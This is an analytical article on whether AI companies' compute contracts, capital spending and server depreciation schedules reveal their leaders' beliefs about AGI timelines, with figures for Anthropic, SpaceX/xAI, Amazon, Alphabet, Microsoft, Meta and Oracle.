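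The contracts also fall well short of some estimates of Anthropic's plans. 22V Research expects Anthropic to have 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade, which would cost at least $300 billion a year at Amodei's prices. Either that estimate includes capacity that Anthropic hasn't yet promised to pay for, or Anthropic is paying much less than Amodei's prices.

### What changed after February

In his February interview with Patel, Amodei warned that overbuying compute could bankrupt an AI company. Anthropic then signed its big Google contract in March, its Amazon contract in April and its first SpaceX agreement in May. Its agreements with those three suppliers now total up to $352 billion. A change in Amodei's beliefs, Anthropic's revenue or the supply of compute might explain these commitments.

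The date Amodei gave for "powerful AI" was about the same in June as in February, and it seems unlikely that a change of mind could have produced a contract as large as Google's within weeks. Anthropic has since told investors that AI may soon speed up its own research dramatically, but it had already signed most of the large contracts by then.

Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) reports revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter, an annual rate of about $19 billion. By the third quarter the annual rate was $68 billion. In February Amodei was arguing against a $5 trillion order, about 260 times annual revenue at the first quarter's pace. The current commitments are 13 times annual revenue. They are about the size he described then, when he said that Anthropic was buying enough compute for hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. If a dollar of compute supports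 $2 of revenue, spending $117 billion a year would support $234 billion. The contracts look more like Amodei's cautious plan than a departure from it.

According to Parekh, Anthropic wanted more capacity than its large cloud partners would provide and thinks those partners increasingly see it as a competitor. That gave it a reason to rent from SpaceX and small suppliers, and through its own program, Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide buildings and power and Anthropic leases the chips.

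Anthropic Direct may be better evidence of its managers' expectations than the $900.9 billion. Cape Fear Advisors says the company secures data center space early but delays committing to chips until it is more certain what it needs. Because chips are the most expensive part of a data center, Anthropic is in effect paying a modest fee for the right to expand quickly. Someone who expected AGI soon but feared bankruptcy should want that right. Someone who expected AGI in ten years would have less use for it, though a fast-growing company that kept running out of compute might do the same.

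### Who loses if Anthropic can't pay

Anthropic's suppliers lend it money to buy from them. Forlini reports that Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Broadcom charges 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If it does, a dollar borrowed today becomes a debt of $1.54 after five years. This arrangement suits a borrower who expects to be much richer by then. It also suits one who is short of cash, but Anthropic had more than $130 billion on hand in October.

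In an earlier *Adding It Up* article, Cape Fear Advisors described a separate company, with about $35 billion of debt, that was set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of that debt, so the lenders could turn to Broadcom for most of their money if Anthropic stopped paying rent. Seven suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed.

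Some smaller suppliers might not survive if Anthropic failed. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the yearly value of each supplier's contract with Anthropic to the supplier's revenue. The contract equaled about 4% of revenue for Google's parent company, 39% for Akamai (whose contract is worth $11.6 billion over seven years), and about 2,300% for Nscale.

This weakens the contracts as evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because some of the money they are risking is other people's. Nor does signing the contracts show that the suppliers believe in AGI. Nscale could multiply its revenue more than twentyfold, and it would want that whether Claude reached AGI or only remained good at programming.

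### xAI rents to its rival

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is also evidence about whether Musk's behavior matches his stated timeline. In January 2026 he said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or 2027. In May, SpaceX began renting computing power to Anthropic, one of xAI's strongest competitors.

Under the terms that SpaceX published in June, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in total, for about 325,000 Nvidia chips in two groups of data centers, Colossus and Colossus II. After three months, either company could leave on 90 days' notice. The companies then enlarged the deal. Anthropic's October filing gives a maximum of $120.5 billion and a rate of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Either company can still use the 90-day clause, but not before January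 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

At the full rate, the contract would bring SpaceX $37 billion a year, about 64% of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

If Musk's dates are right, those chips will be extremely valuable in 2027, and SpaceX can't take all of them back before the end of May. Until then, Anthropic can use them to improve Claude. A leader who thought that the first company to build superintelligence would control it should be very reluctant to help a competitor. SpaceX wanted the money, but it could have raised some of it from investors or rented the chips to customers that weren't building rival models.

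By October SpaceX had agreed to wait longer to recover its chips in exchange for about two and a half times as much money each month, just when Musk's forecast should have made flexibility most valuable. The best defense of his sincerity is the original exit clause, since someone who expected to need every chip at an uncertain date might well rent them out in the meantime and insist on being able to recover them quickly. Musk wrote in May that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX's lawyers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator, that the company could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models.

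xAI may also have more chips than its researchers can use well. In that case renting some out costs it little, and tells us more about xAI's prospects than about Musk's dates. He could sincerely expect superhuman AI in 2027 and think that another company will probably build it. Suppose that 30% of sincere leaders and 60% of insincere ones would rent this much capacity to a rival. The contract should then lower an observer's confidence in Musk's sincerity from 50% to 33%. It is stronger evidence against the idea that he expects xAI to win a race that will end in 2027.

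### The commitments compared

The table compares what the three companies have published. The ratios for OpenAI and Anthropic use 2026 revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $50 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third. OpenAI's $856 billion is a plan, while Anthropic's totals are contracts, so OpenAI's higher ratio doesn't show that it has taken the bigger risk.

| Company | Total | Binding share | Term | Ratio to revenue |
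|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (July 2026 plan) | About $856 billion | Undisclosed | 2026 to 2030 | 24 |
| Anthropic, all contracts | $900.9 billion | Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters | To 2045 | 18 |
| Anthropic, due by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | Not published separately | October 2026 to 2030 | 9 |
| xAI, as a buyer | No comparable figure, because SpaceX builds its own data centers | – | – | – |
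| xAI's owner SpaceX, as Anthropic's supplier | Up to $120.5 billion | Roughly a quarter | Into 2029 | 2 (SpaceX's revenue at its third-quarter pace) |

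## Capital spending compared with each company's outlook

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so much of what they have promised to spend will go to companies that build data centers. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet, build them for customers as well as for themselves, while Meta builds mainly for itself. Analysts call these five companies hyperscalers.

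Amazon plans more capital spending than Alphabet in 2026, although their leaders' outlooks on AGI would suggest the opposite. Hassabis, at Alphabet, expects AGI by late 2029, while Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gives no date. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, and Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion.

### The plans for 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks what four of the companies tell investors they will spend. The table shows their plans for 2026, in billions of dollars, as of January, July and October.

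| Company | January | July | October | Spent July to September | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 | +118% |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 | +114% |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 | +30% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 | +80% |
| All four | Over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | Over 210 | +84% |

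Microsoft's spending grew 30%, much more slowly than the others'. That figure compares its latest quarter with the same quarter of 2025, when it spent $34.9 billion, a record at the time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Gold Rush*.

Nearly all of the increase in planned spending came by the end of July. The companies mostly told investors they were planning to spend more because demand for AI computing far exceeded what they could supply (IT之家's *数据中心四巨头未来数年将投入2.4万亿美元，豪赌AI基础设施* (2026), citing a Bloomberg analysis). To reach even the bottom of its range, Alphabet must spend $63 billion in the last quarter of 2026, more than it spent in all of 2024.

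The guidance for 2027 is vaguer. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". IT之家 reported in October that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts Meta would keep investing heavily. Microsoft expects to spend over $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). That pace would come to more than $200 billion a year. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry agrees to slow down.

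Capital spending leaves out data centers that someone else builds for a company. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the Louisiana site from 2029 and the Texas site from 2028. Its partners will pay the other $33 billion, which won't appear in Meta's capital spending.

### Spending compared with size

A budget of $140 billion is a bigger commitment for Meta than $220 billion is for Amazon, which had more than three times Meta's revenue in 2025. Dividing each plan by the company's revenue or operating cash flow helps account for this difference in size. Operating cash flow is the cash that a business brings in before it buys any lasting assets.

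The table does both, using the middle of each range and the companies' results for 2025. Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its row compares the $50 billion it planned for the year to May 2026 with its results for the previous year. Apple's row shows what it actually spent in the year to September 2025.

| Company | Leaders' outlook on AGI | Capital spending | Share of revenue | Share of operating cash flow |
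|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Jassy: no date, but AI will shrink the corporate workforce within a few years | $220 billion | 31% | 158% |
| Alphabet | Hassabis: late 2028 to late 2029. Legg: 65% before 2028 | $200 billion | 50% | 121% |
| Microsoft | Nadella: no date, and companies that declare AGI are gaming benchmarks | $170 billion | 56% | 106% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: no date, but superintelligence is "in sight" | $140 billion | 70% | 121% |
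| Oracle | No date | $50 billion | 87% | 240% |
| Apple | No date | $13 billion | 3% | 11% |

Of the big four, Amazon has the highest capital spending in dollars and Meta the lowest. Relative to revenue, the order reverses, with Meta highest and Amazon lowest. Relative to cash flow, Amazon is highest, Alphabet and Meta are level, and Microsoft is lowest. Oracle spends more than any of the four relative to both its revenue and its cash flow.

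Operating cash flow is a better measure than revenue of how much a company is risking. Most of what a shopper pays Amazon goes to the makers of the goods and the people who deliver them, so Amazon can afford to invest far less than its revenue suggests. A company whose capital spending exceeds its operating cash flow has to use up savings, borrow or sell shares. Oracle and Amazon are spending the most relative to their operating cash flow, and neither company's leaders give a date for AGI.

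The percentages are somewhat too high, because the companies have grown since 2025. Figures in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) imply that Alphabet spent 89% of its operating cash flow over the 12 months to September. The share was 121% in the last three of those months, though a European fine and a growing stock of unsold equipment temporarily reduced operating cash flow. Figures from Meta (2026) put its share at 79% for the first half of the year, and the share passed 100% in the third quarter. Chittum reports that Amazon's spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $42.4 billion over the latest 12 months.

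Apple brings in about as much cash as Meta but spent less than a tenth of what Meta plans to spend. It has been raising its AI spending but remains far behind the other technology giants (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025). A rich technology company can therefore choose not to build on this scale. Apple's lower spending doesn't mean its managers doubt AI, because the company has no cloud customers to supply. In January 2026 it also arranged to base its own AI models on Google's Gemini, which lets it offer advanced AI without paying the full cost of developing it.

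### Why Amazon spends the most

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power to other companies. Its revenue grew 37% in the second quarter, the fastest rate since late 2021. Jassy said that even a $220 billion budget wouldn't let AWS meet all the demand. He compares the current spending to AWS's early years, when Amazon also paid for data centers well before they earned a return.

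In October Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the cost over 25 years might be more convenient, but that Amazon could afford its plan. He told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and reach $1 trillion of annual revenue in five to ten years. AWS took in about $129 billion in 2025. If it grows 35% in 2026 and 40% in each of the next two years, it will take in about $340 billion in 2028. In its July presentation, OpenAI forecast $350 billion for 2030.

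So Jassy is about as optimistic about AWS as OpenAI was about itself, but his forecast doesn't require AGI. AWS could reach $1 trillion by 2036 if it grew only 14% a year after 2028. To reach it by 2031, AWS would have to keep growing at about 43% a year, which is harder to imagine without AI that can do a large share of people's work.

Fitzgerald also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it presents its results. In October, Amazon didn't mention it, and neither did Google, despite Hassabis's timeline. They talked about server costs and cloud growth instead. This is weak evidence about what Google's managers believe, because finance chiefs have good legal reasons to avoid predictions they can't support. But it suggests the managers thought they could justify a $200 billion budget without AGI.

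Amazon has the largest budget partly because it also runs a retail business, and some of its spending has little to do with AI. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter. Much of the rest pays for retail, including warehouses and delivery. If AWS gets the same share of the annual budget, it will spend about $143 billion, which is less than Alphabet or Microsoft plans to spend and about the same as Meta. Fitzgerald gives AWS's share as 73%, which would raise the figure to about $160 billion, still less than Alphabet or Microsoft plans to spend.

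### Commitments and double counting

Data centers take so long to build that a company can't change this year's spending much when its leaders change their minds, but it can sign new contracts more quickly. By late October, the five hyperscalers had promised to spend more than $3 trillion, with $1.3 trillion for leases that hadn't started and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, according to a Bloomberg count reported by IT之家. Alphabet had promised over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta over $800 billion. Nearly half of Meta's total was for data center leases, some with payments spread over 30 years.

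These totals don't measure quite the same thing at each company. Meta's includes consumer devices such as headsets, while Alphabet's and Amazon's include licenses for films and other content. None includes existing debts or leases. Morgan Stanley reached a similar total of about $3 trillion for a different group of seven companies, and estimated that the seven also had $770 billion of debts and leases on their balance sheets (Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026)).

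*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that haven't started. Together these equal about two years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, compared with about three years for Meta and 13 for Anthropic. Alphabet's commitments to suppliers grew about eightfold in a year, faster than its customers' commitments for future business, which rose from a little under $160 billion to $567.7 billion.

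Alphabet's managers must expect to need far more computing than customers have ordered. Some of it will run Google's own products, including the Gemini app, which has a billion users. Google Cloud's recent growth could also explain much of the gap. Its revenue rose 103% in a year (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), and a business whose sales are doubling can't wait for every order before it buys chips. The commitments are strong evidence that Alphabet expects several more years of fast growth, but only weak evidence that it expects AGI.

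Adding AI companies' computing commitments to their cloud providers' commitments counts some of the same spending twice. OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft hold, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*. If Anthropic orders $100 billion of computing from Google, and Google orders $60 billion of chips and electricity to provide it, the two commitments add up to $160 billion, even though Anthropic's payments will cover Google's costs for the same data centers. An estimate of the AI industry's spending that adds Anthropic's $900.9 billion to the hyperscalers' $3 trillion includes this double counting.

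Treating Google's order as separate evidence would count Anthropic's belief twice. Google's order is mainly evidence that Google expects Anthropic to pay, whereas Anthropic's own order is evidence of what its managers expect from AI. Google would have made the same purchases for any customer that seemed able to pay, so they should leave an observer's confidence in a leader's sincerity at about the earlier 57%. Treating them as new evidence, as strong as Anthropic's contracts, would raise that confidence to 64%.

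Oracle is probably the most extreme example. Its largest known contract, reportedly worth $300 billion, is with OpenAI, so Oracle's spending, which is enormous for its size, partly reflects OpenAI's plans. Oracle was the first large technology company whose AI data centers made its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) negative, and it doesn't expect free cash flow to be positive again until 2028. It wants suppliers to lend it money and customers to pay in advance so that it can put up less of its own cash at the start of a project, which reduces how much it risks on its own view of AI.

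Some of the orders also come from businesses that the cloud companies partly own. Alphabet's $567.7 billion in orders includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion for other companies' data centers and power equipment, and will have to pay some of those companies' bills if their tenants don't. Google also invests in Anthropic, which then spends money at Google. According to TweakTown, the Financial Times has concluded that the whole bet depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising money.

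This is less of a problem for Meta, which has no large cloud business and so can't justify its spending by orders from AI companies. Zuckerberg also controls the company, so its budget should be better evidence of its leader's beliefs than any other hyperscaler's. The main alternative explanation is advertising, since AI helps Meta choose which posts and ads to show. Meta's revenue grew 26% in the third quarter. If 60% of sincere founders and 40% of insincere ones in Zuckerberg's position would spend this much, an observer who was 50% confident in his sincerity should be 60% confident after seeing the budget.

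### What happened when outlooks changed

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are such different businesses that comparing each company with its own past may be more useful than comparing them with each other. If belief in AGI drives spending, a company should spend more after its leader becomes more confident and less after its leader becomes more doubtful.

Microsoft's spending seems at first to match the skepticism Nadella expressed in a February 2025 podcast interview. Within days of the interview, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data centers in the United States. A month later, they said it had abandoned projects totaling two gigawatts in the United States and Europe over the previous six months.

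But most of those decisions came before the interview, and Microsoft's smaller role in supplying OpenAI explains them better. TD Cowen attributed the retreat largely to Microsoft's choice not to provide more computing for training OpenAI's models. In January, Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI, which was turning to Oracle. The analysts said Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up. Microsoft also kept to its overall plan to spend about $80 billion in the year to June 2025, then spent its record $34.9 billion in the following quarter.

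Microsoft's cut to its planned spending in October 2026, from $175 billion to $170 billion, is even weaker evidence of doubt. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had grown 48% in a year.

It is also unclear which leader's outlook to compare with Microsoft's budget. In February 2026, a Fortune headline reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, expected AI to automate all white-collar work within 18 months. That is earlier than Hassabis's date for AGI. Using Suleyman's view instead of Nadella's would move Microsoft from the most skeptical company in the comparison to the most confident.

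Meta gives a better test because its leader announced a new aim at a known time. Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and published his letter about superintelligence at the end of July. Meta's 2025 budget hardly changed after that. Meta had already raised it in April, to between $64 billion and $72 billion. By October the range was $70 billion to $72 billion, as Newsday reported. Any effect should have appeared in the 2026 plan, since Meta had time to order more for that year.

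The table compares growth in capital spending in the year of the announcement with planned growth the following year. Microsoft's figures are for calendar years, and the figures for 2026 plans are again the midpoint of each range.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan | Growth in 2025 | Planned growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78 billion | $128 billion | $220 billion | 65% | 71% |
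| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion | $200 billion | 74% | 119% |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion | $170 billion | 56% | 44% |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $140 billion | 84% | 94% |

Meta's growth rate rose by 10 percentage points after Zuckerberg's announcement, compared with an average change of +13 points at the other three companies. If Meta would otherwise have followed the others, the announcement had no visible effect on its spending.

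Zuckerberg may have expected superintelligence well before he announced it, and Meta's capital spending grew the fastest of the four in 2025. The date of an announcement is a poor guide to when someone formed a belief, so it is hard to use public statements to test whether beliefs affect spending.

His later statements don't closely match changes in the budget either. When Meta released its results in April 2026, he said it was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people" (Meta). In the July release, he talked about the core business, new products and selling to companies, and didn't mention superintelligence. Meta still raised the low end of its planned spending range that day and again in October. In October, it told investors that Muse, its AI model, was expensive to run but should become more than ten times cheaper within a year, and profitable once enough revenue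 came in, which is a case a company could make for any promising product.

Meta's share price has had little visible effect on its spending plans. Its shares fell in October 2025 after it warned of higher spending, yet three months later it announced a 2026 budget far above the previous year's. Its shares rose by as much as 7% after the October 2026 results, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Zuckerberg can largely ignore unhappy shareholders, and Meta plans to issue non-voting shares, which would let it raise cash without weakening his control.

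Alphabet's Hassabis brought his AGI estimate forward by about a year between May and October 2026. In July, Alphabet raised its budget by $20 billion from January's level as its cloud orders passed $500 billion, and its shares fell more than 3% in response (财联社's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价？* (2026)). The growth in orders would explain the larger budget even if Hassabis hadn't changed his mind, and outsiders can't tell whether his view also mattered.

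Alphabet's spending may soon provide a cleaner test of whether the company believes AGI is coming. Its shares fell almost 13% on October 29, their worst day ever, after revenue and profit missed expectations. It had already said that spending would increase significantly in 2027. If Alphabet cuts that plan while orders keep growing and Hassabis keeps his AGI date, investors' patience will seem to affect spending more than his timeline does. If it raises the plan even though orders slow and investors object, that would be much better evidence of belief in AGI than anything in its budget so far.

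### How much a few companies can show

Four companies are too few to support a statistical claim about beliefs and spending. There are 24 ways to rank them, so even a perfect match between leaders' confidence and spending would happen by chance one time in 24. The comparison is weaker still because only Alphabet's leaders give dates, which leaves one company to compare with three others. If timelines had no effect, Alphabet would still have a one-in-four chance of ranking first in spending.

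Alphabet's capital spending ranks second in dollars, third as a share of revenue, roughly tied with Meta for second as a share of cash flow, and first in planned growth. Someone who wanted to show that beliefs about AGI timelines drive spending could cite only growth. If the four measures were unrelated to timelines and to one another, Alphabet would have a 68% chance of ranking first on at least one. The actual measures overlap, which lowers that chance, but it is still high enough that ranking first in growth is weak evidence.

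Amazon and Oracle are spending more on AI data centers than their businesses bring in, and their leaders have given investors the ordinary reason that customers have ordered more computing than they can supply. Even these few companies are enough to disprove some people's claim that nobody would spend this much without expecting AGI soon. Jassy might privately expect AGI in 2028, but he could approve Amazon's budget without expecting it.

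## What depreciation schedules imply

Hyperscalers have to estimate how long their servers will stay useful. Amazon's managers don't have to disclose their views on AGI, but they need this estimate to prepare the company's accounts, and auditors check it. Servers bought at the end of 2026 with an estimated life of six years should last until the end of 2032, after most of the dates that AI leaders give for AGI. So the estimate might seem a good guide to what managers expect.

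### How a useful life changes profit

When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the server's useful life instead of subtracting the whole price from profit in the year of purchase. The yearly charge is called depreciation. Suppose a company pays $100 billion for servers that bring in $30 billion a year after running costs. The table shows the result in billions of dollars.

| Useful life | Yearly depreciation | Yearly profit until the charge ends |
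|---|---|---|
| Six years | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Five years | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Three years | 33.3 | −3.3 |

The company spends the same cash in every row, and the charges always total $100 billion. A longer life only moves some of them into later years. But a company that buys more servers every year can keep reporting higher profits for a long time, because the charges it has put off are small relative to its growing business.

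The fleet in the example is roughly the size of Meta's. Meta's servers and network equipment had cost $98.0 billion by the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*.

Managers can also revise an asset's estimated life partway through, and under US rules the new estimate affects only future charges. If the company started with a life of four years, it would have $25 billion left to charge after three. Extending the life to six years would spread that over three years instead of one, cutting the next annual charge from $25 billion to $8.3 billion. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) thinks this rule is a bigger problem for investors than the lives themselves, which he doesn't find unreasonable. He also objects that US rules don't make companies split an asset into parts with separate lives, so a chip could share a schedule with equipment that ages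 more slowly.

### What the companies assume

| Company | Useful life of servers | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five to six years | Five to six in 2024, then back to five for some servers in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Six years | Four to six in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Four to six in July 2022 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Four to five in two steps in 2022, then 5.5 in 2025 |
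| Oracle | Six years | Five to six in mid-2024 |

According to Elder's *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*, the big technology companies have been lengthening the useful lives over which they depreciate equipment since 2020, and only Amazon has shortened them, in 2025. Alphabet's 2023 extension added about $3 billion to its expected profit for that year.

Amazon and Meta changed their depreciation schedules in opposite directions in January 2025. On January 1, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers and network equipment from six years to five. Amazon (2026), in *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, attributes the cut to faster technological development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". The cut added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025. Amazon had forecast that it would reduce operating income by $0.7 billion, according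 to Usvyatsky (2025), in *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings*. The $1.4 billion includes depreciation on equipment that Amazon bought during the year.

In January 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it was extending the estimated useful life of its servers to 5.5 years, which it expected to save about $2.9 billion of depreciation that year. The change saved about that much and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Meta's estimate was still shorter than Microsoft's six years, and The Stack called it conservative by comparison.

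Both companies could be right, because Amazon rents servers to customers who can switch to a competitor with newer chips, while Meta can use its old servers for less demanding work, such as choosing which ads to show.

Microsoft's estimate is the hardest to interpret. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* reports that the company justified the 2022 change by citing better software for running its equipment and advances in technology. Amazon later cited technological advances as a reason to shorten useful lives. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft still gives a range of two to six years for servers and network equipment without saying where AI chips fall, so it could be depreciating them over three years or six.

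The main change announced in 2026 came in July, when Microsoft told investors that it was extending the estimated lives of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. This will barely affect its profit for the year, but it lowers reported capital spending. A lease that covers most of a building's life counts as capital spending, while a shorter one counts as ordinary rent. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. Microsoft's July spending plan for 2026 was therefore lower than it would have been under the old estimate, although the company expected to build just as much.

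Microsoft's estimate that its offices have a useful life of 25 years is weak evidence about whether Nadella expects AGI, even though owning such an office seems odd for anyone who expects AGI to empty it. Microsoft based the estimate on how long its buildings have lasted, and changing the estimate cost it nothing.

### Burry's accusation

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the big technology companies of inflating their profits by overstating the useful lives of their servers, which he called one of the most common frauds of modern times. He argued that Nvidia releases better chips every two or three years, so companies shouldn't depreciate servers over six. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that in 2028 this would inflate Oracle's profits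 by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

If Burry is right about how long servers last, his total is probably now too low. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026. Suppose 60% of that, or $438 billion, goes on servers. Depreciation would be $73 billion a year over six years, or $146 billion a year over three. The $73 billion annual difference would add up to $146 billion over 2027 and 2028 for servers bought in 2026 alone.

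"Fraud" is the wrong word, though, because the companies publish their useful-life estimates, and investors can roughly redo the calculations with a life they find more plausible. It is fairer to ask whether the estimates are too long.

### Do old chips stay useful?

Nvidia replied that its customers choose lives of four to six years because that is how long they use the chips. Its finance chief told investors in November 2025 that A100 chips shipped about six years earlier were still fully in use. A Google executive said the same of the company's own seven- and eight-year-old AI chips. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that Nadella said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

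The chips certainly keep working for years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them, and that Microsoft had retired its V100s a year earlier, eight years after their launch. Neither company retired the chips because they had stopped working. These figures count from the launch, so a chip that Google bought two years later would have served for only seven years.

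Critics often cite a 9% annual failure rate from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips. Zeoli explains that Meta was counting interruptions, most of which a restart can fix. At an American supercomputing center, operators replaced six cards in total, an annual rate of 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s.

Burry answered that a chip can be busy without being worth much. Airlines keep old planes for the busiest weeks of the year, and those planes earn far less than new ones. Rajgopal similarly argues that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment was a bad one.

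Rental prices are better evidence because customers pay them. At the height of the 2023 shortage, renting an H100 could cost around $8 an hour. By late 2025 many providers charged between $2 and $3, a drop of roughly 40% a year. Yet CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, said that autumn that it had found a new contract for a large group of H100s at a price within 5% of the original. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin, and that shortages and gluts move prices so much that the price at any one time can mislead in either direction.

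Demand for older chips looked strong in 2026. The original terms of Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX work out to about $5.30 per chip per hour. That price includes electricity, buildings and many newer chips, so it doesn't mean that H100 rents had doubled. The oldest chips in the Colossus data center date from 2024 and will be almost five years old when the agreement is due to end in May 2029. SpaceX evidently hopes to be paid for them until then, although Anthropic can leave sooner.

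Most of this evidence supports a life longer than three years, but not charging the same amount every year. If the price of a chip's work falls 25% a year for six years, the chip brings in 70% of its revenue in the first three, while the usual schedule charges only half of its cost in that time. For $100 billion of servers, matching the charges to revenue would raise the first-year charge from $16.7 billion to $30.4 billion. Zeoli therefore thinks the companies' current margins look too good because the charges are equal, not because six years is too long. This seems the most convincing version of the complaint, since the companies have bought so much recently that most of their AI chips are still in their early years, when equal charges are too low.

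### What a believer in short timelines would choose

Someone who expects AGI soon might expect chips to improve very fast, especially if AI systems help design them. Faster improvement should shorten the useful life of existing chips. But AGI could also create so much demand for computing power that every working chip stays in use.

Suppose a chip's work sells for $3 an hour at first, and electricity and other running costs are 50 cents an hour. The company should switch the chip off when the price falls below 50 cents. The table shows how long the price takes to fall that far, assuming that AGI arrives within three years if it arrives at all.

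| Yearly fall in price | One-time effect of AGI on the price | Years worth running |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 6.2 |
| 45% | None | 3.0 |
| 45% | Triples it | 4.8 |
| 45% | Raises it sevenfold | 6.3 |

An outsider can't tell from a six-year depreciation schedule in an annual report whether a company's managers expect AGI. A manager who expects steady progress and no AGI would choose about six years, but so would one who expects very fast progress and an AGI that makes computing power seven times as valuable. A manager who expects better chips but no surge in demand should choose three years.

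Comparing the companies' depreciation schedules doesn't help much either in judging whether their leaders believe in AGI. If short useful lives were a sign of that belief, Amazon would stand out, though Jassy gives no date. Long lives as a sign would fit Alphabet, but Microsoft and Oracle use them too. Meta lengthened the useful lives it assumes about six months before Zuckerberg published his letter about superintelligence.

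The people who set these estimates also have to satisfy auditors, who want evidence. The easiest evidence to produce is how long earlier servers lasted. If a finance chief wanted to cut the life to three years because the chief executive expected AGI, they would have little to show the auditors. The rules for writing off equipment early are also lenient. Rajgopal explains that a company has to do so only when the cash it expects from a group of assets, without discounting for time, falls below their value in the accounts.

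Managers have a reason to prefer long equipment lives, which raise the profits they report to shareholders in the near term. Alphabet had $203.7 billion of technical infrastructure at the end of 2025, about 60% of it servers and network equipment. Cutting the life of that equipment from six years to three could add as much as $20 billion to a year's depreciation, or somewhat less because some of it is already fully depreciated. Taxes don't give managers a reason to prefer shorter lives, because since 2025 American companies have generally been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it, whatever life they choose for their accounts.

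Amazon's cut is stronger evidence of what managers believe than Meta's extension, because investors reward long lives. Amazon accepted lower reported profits, and it had little reason to do so unless its managers thought some servers were aging faster. But they could think that without expecting AGI soon, since they only had to believe that AI hardware was improving quickly, as nearly everyone in the industry did. If 25% of companies whose leaders privately expect AGI soon would make such a cut, and 20% of other companies would, an observer who was 50% confident that Amazon's leaders expected AGI soon should become 56% confident. For a six-year life, the two percentages would be almost equal, so the observer's confidence should barely change.

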